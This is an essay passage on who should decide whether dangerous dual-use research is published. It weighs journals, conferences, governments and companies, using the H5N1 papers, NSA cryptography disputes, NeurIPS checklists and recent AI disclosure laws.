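The more parties that can each veto publication, the more likely it is that a useful paper will be wrongly blocked. Suppose a useful and fairly safe paper needs the consent of a university, a funder, a journal, a government department and a security agency. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one blocks the paper is 41 per cent.

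The harm an extra reviewer does therefore depends on how many teams have the result. If each of the ten teams must also satisfy its own review board, and each board independently errs 10 per cent of the time, a harmful method gets out only if a team and its board are both wrong. This lowers the chance of release from 65 per cent to just under 10. A harmless and useful method will still almost certainly be published, since only one of the ten pairs needs to approve it. But if only one team has a useful method, the second check raises the chance of losing it from 10 per cent to 19. Unlike a wrong release, though, a wrong refusal can be reversed later.

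Bostrom and his colleagues admit that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most of the people who could have leaked them presumably thought doing so was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises this admission. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority for other reasons, so that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

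Another reply is that Ellsberg's case doesn't fit the model. The officials who kept quiet worked for the government that the papers embarrassed, so they were hardly impartial judges of the common good. A researcher has good reason to defer to ten other teams who would like to publish but think it unsafe, and much less reason to defer to colleagues whose employer would suffer from the disclosure.

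### Four possible deciders

In practice, researchers can hand the decision to journals and their advisers, conferences, governments or companies.

| Who decides | What it knows | What it stands to gain | How people correct its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals and advisory boards | The paper, the science, and some security information if officials share it | Journals gain readers and prestige from important papers | A second review before publication |
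| Conferences | The paper, and whatever its authors admit about its uses | Good papers, quickly | New rules the following year |
| Governments | Classified threats, but often little about a new field | National security, and freedom from blame | Courts, elections and later policies |
| Companies | Their own unpublished work, in detail | Secrecy from rivals, and good publicity | Staff, regulators and rival researchers |

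### Journals, advisers and the bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories submitted papers on how they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin sent its own to *Nature*. The virus rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

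The papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the American advisory committee that Thomas Douglas gave as an example of regulators doing some of their share. Its voting members come from fields such as microbiology, public health, national security, law enforcement and scientific publishing, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) announced on 20 December that the health department had agreed and passed this non-binding advice to the authors and editors. Officials also promised to work on a secure way of giving the details to people who needed them for public health.

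In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. By then the authors had explained their results at a World Health Organization meeting, and the board had heard a classified briefing and new evidence about how the virus was evolving. In April the health secretary and the head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) accepted the new advice, as The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt* reported.

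The majority thought the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. It also thought knowing the mutations could help officials watch for dangerous strains in birds and pigs. It worried that other countries would see the United States as hiding useful health information and would share less of their own. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's altered viruses appeared as dangerous as the natural strain, and that his paper would directly help someone misuse them. They doubted that the benefits would come soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

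The board corrected its advice in time because it gave it before publication. The reversal also shows how much the board depended on the authors, since much of the disagreement was about what their own viruses could do. The dissent is a reason for some caution about the final vote, because eighteen well-informed people with access to secret intelligence still could not agree on whether the altered virus was lethal.

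The board had asked for a secure way to share sensitive details only with people who needed them, which nobody could provide. It still wanted one in March 2012, but said that this raised complicated legal questions. Officials therefore had to choose between releasing the details to everyone and withholding them even from people who needed them.

The year-long research pause, which Thomas Douglas offered as evidence that scientists can slow a field down, did not settle the question of publication either. According to Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025), the main authors and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to stop certain experiments for 60 days, and later extended the pause. They had not agreed to withhold any results, and both papers came out during the pause. The scientists whose work had stopped also decided when it was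 safe to resume. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that 40 scientists ended the pause on 23 January 2013 with a letter supporting new work in countries that had dealt with the safety issues.

Evans, Selgelid and Simpson argue in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (2022) that scientists need publications for their careers and publishers need them for profit, and that neither group usually has the security expertise or classified information to judge the risk. In 2005, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity unanimously approved the publication in *Science* of a paper on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus, which had killed at least 50 million people. The journal's editor said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it.

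An author whose paper one journal rejects as too dangerous can try another. If ten journals each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly accepting it, an author who tries all ten has a 65 per cent chance of getting it published. So journals need to follow a common rule, or at least tell one another about such rejections.

### Conferences and impact statements

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where reviewers have a few weeks to read thousands of papers and can't investigate each one as the board investigated the flu papers. In 2020 NeurIPS instead required every paper to have a statement of its broader impact, including its ethical aspects and possible effects on society.

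Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample of these statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Authors wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but they varied in how specific they were and how much they said about harms as well as benefits. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers. They concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of what authors write.

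NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. In the 2025 version, authors had to indicate whether their paper discussed its possible good and bad effects on society, and whether it described safeguards for any data or models with a high risk of misuse. They could answer "no" or "not applicable" if they gave a reason, but the conference rejected papers that left out the checklist. In its guidance, NeurIPS accepted that much research is foundational and has no particular application, but asked authors to point out any direct path to a harmful use.

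This rule is sensible for value-neutral results. The team that found the flaw would have to mention break-ins, but someone who found a slightly faster way to train any neural network would not have to imagine every crime that people might commit with one. The checklist also makes it harder for authors to claim that they never thought of misuse.

But the conference still relies on the authors' judgement, and authors who want their paper accepted have a reason to make the danger sound manageable. Many also post their papers online before the reviewers see them. In those cases, rejecting a paper denies the authors credit for the work but doesn't stop thieves from reading it.

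### Governments and secret codes

A government may know about dangers that no editor has heard of. In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, wrote to a professional society of engineers to warn that presenting cryptography papers at international meetings might break the law on arms exports. At a conference that October, Martin Hellman of Stanford gave talks in place of two of his students so that the students would not bear the legal risk.

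Justice Department lawyers advised in 1978 that the government could not constitutionally use export rules to make private researchers get permission before publishing cryptographic ideas. That year the government placed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, was trying to patent, but withdrew the order after protests. In 1981 a study group that included academics and an NSA lawyer proposed a compromise in which cryptographers would send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he opposed even voluntary review.

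The NSA knew which foreign codes it could break, but it could not tell a mathematician without revealing a secret. It was also poorly placed to judge the benefits of publication, because it would lose intelligence if a foreign army adopted a stronger code but gain little if a bank or a hospital did. The methods that Hellman and others published now protect online payments and medical records. Outsiders don't know what intelligence the government lost, so they can't be sure that the agency was wrong overall, but it was clearly wrong to look mainly at the losses.

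Evans and colleagues think that regulators of science generally overestimate the harm of research and underestimate its benefit. People will blame an official if research he allowed leads to an epidemic, but nobody will thank him if it leads to a cure in twenty years. Researchers who cannot predict regulators' decisions may avoid harmless projects as well as dangerous ones.

Evans and his colleagues still think governments may censor the most dangerous results, such as an easy way to make something like smallpox. They would borrow two safeguards from free speech law. The first is to separate the body that judges research from the agencies with a stake in it. The NSABB failed this test because the NIH both ran it and funded the kind of research it reviewed, and in 2014 the NIH dismissed the board's original members. The second is to require stronger reasons for more intrusive measures. Before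 suppressing a result, a regulator would have to show that the suppression served a compelling interest, covered no more than necessary, and was the least restrictive way to serve that interest.

Their example of a well-limited restriction concerns a new type of botulinum toxin that had no known antitoxin. The researchers who found it withheld its genetic sequence, then published it in June 2015 after learning that an existing antitoxin worked. They knew in advance what would allow them to publish. The board's original advice on the flu papers set no such condition, because the danger it was meant to guard against might last indefinitely.

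### The present American policy on dangerous biology

The American government now mostly tries to stop dangerous biological experiments before there is anything to publish. A policy that the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July bars federal agencies from funding experiments that have a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if this could have serious consequences for society. These include making the agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, interprets the policy as ruling out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

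If such a result is only possible, an independent body must first confirm that the project falls outside the ban. The scientist must assess the danger herself before applying and confirm her conclusion in writing. If her work unexpectedly crosses the line, she must stop and report it within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report this, she could lose federal funding for up to five years.

The government's approach to publication is much milder. If a journal asks authors to identify research of this kind, the authors must describe the precautions they took. The policy encourages journals to set up special reviews but does not require them to. An editor who received Fouchier's paper today would have about as much freedom as the editor of *Science* had in 2011. In 2016 the NSABB concluded that the government has "no authority to mandate redaction" of papers it does not own or control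 (quoted by Evans and his colleagues).

The government can restrict research earlier and more firmly by controlling its funding than by asking editors for redactions, but this approach leaves gaps. Purely computational work is generally exempt, even if it is used to design a new virus, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on an official list of concern. The funding ban also does not cover work that private donors fund. Epstein notes that extending the previous policy to private research would have required new regulations or a new law, and the officials who wrote the current policy concede that a complete ban would require legislation.

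By contrast, under an earlier American rule, the health department would from 2013 fund experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible only if, among other conditions, it expected scientists to share the results widely. Presumably officials thought research this dangerous was worth doing only if many people would benefit. They also had to consider publication before funding the work, when a scientist who could not accept their decision could still choose another project.

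Scientists have criticised the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research from both sides. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, cites the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls but thinks the wording is so unclear that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it will discourage all research on infectious disease. Agencies have 180 days to publish detailed guidance, so it is too early to say who is right. In the meantime, scientists who want the government to decide what is too dangerous to publish cannot be sure what it will count as dangerous.

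### Companies and what they must disclose

Companies know the most about their unpublished AI research, but they also have the most obvious conflict of interest. Withholding a method may protect the public, but it also protects the company's lead over its rivals. OpenAI cited both safety and competition as reasons for disclosing so little about GPT-4.

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, feared that laboratories would cite misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves, and that secrecy would give a few rich companies and countries control of the technology. They suggested that the field settle who takes part in these decisions, what process they follow and who pays for it, as biologists and computer security researchers had begun to do. Google already reviewed its research for possible abuse before releasing it,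 but a private review does not remove the conflict between preventing misuse and keeping a commercial advantage, because outsiders can't see how the company weighed the two.

Lawmakers have since begun to require some disclosure. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a full report on each of these models. They also publish a summary if needed to assess or reduce the risks, but may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

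California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives the public more information. Large developers must publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send state officials regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which partly fills the gap that AI Frontiers described. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report incidents.

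Both states let companies redact their publications to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons. In California, the company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This helps separate commercial reasons from public ones, because investigators can later compare the company's explanation with the original.

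These laws cover warning people of risks and don't govern which methods a company may publish. A developer could report its model's dangers perfectly and then release a paper that helped everyone else build one like it. The laws also apply only to a few very large developers, so they would give the flaw-finding team no guidance.

### When a researcher can hand over the judgement

Thomas Douglas's division of moral labour works only if someone else takes on the responsibility that scientists give up. Heather Douglas warned that scientists who give it up will also lose control of their work, though the loss is fairly small for a single publication decision. The flaw-finding team might gladly accept that loss. Its members understand search algorithms but know little about how thieves operate, and each has an interest in publishing because a famous paper would bring them credit.

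The team still has to consider the dangers itself, because none of the four deciders is good enough yet. Conference organizers would ask the team about the dangers and largely rely on its answer. A government agency reviewing the grant application would have seen only a plan, perhaps years before the team learned that the method worked on drug pumps. If the team worked for a company, its managers would know the result well but would profit from one of the possible decisions. Journal editors could look more closely, but they would want a good paper, and the rival's journal might decide differently.

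An improved version of the NSABB would come closest. It would need members who understood software, hospitals and computer crime, and neither the team's funder nor its competitors should choose them. It would have to read the actual draft and know enough about rival groups to ask them to wait too. If it told the team to withhold the method, it should give reasons and say what would end the delay, as with the botulinum toxin. It should also be required to consider the hospitals that would suffer if maintainers never got the method. Otherwise it would have the bias that Evans and his colleagues describe.

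A team could then obey the board in good conscience, even if it thought the board was mistaken. If the team published anyway, it would be trusting the judgement that the curse gives it reason to doubt. The team would still have to tell the board everything relevant, including facts that weighed against publication, and return to the board if it learned something new. It could not send the paper to several boards and obey whichever one approved it.

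Permission to publish would leave the team more freedom than an order to wait, because the team could still choose not to publish. A member who still saw a clear and severe danger should tell the board what she thought it had missed, and could reasonably hold the paper back while the board reconsidered. If the board heard her out and still disagreed, she would have to consider that she might be the one person who had overestimated the danger. An order to wait could also be wrong, for instance if officials were hiding a flaw so they could exploit it. The board would then no longer be doing the job for which she had deferred to it, and she would have to decide for herself how to warn the hospitals.
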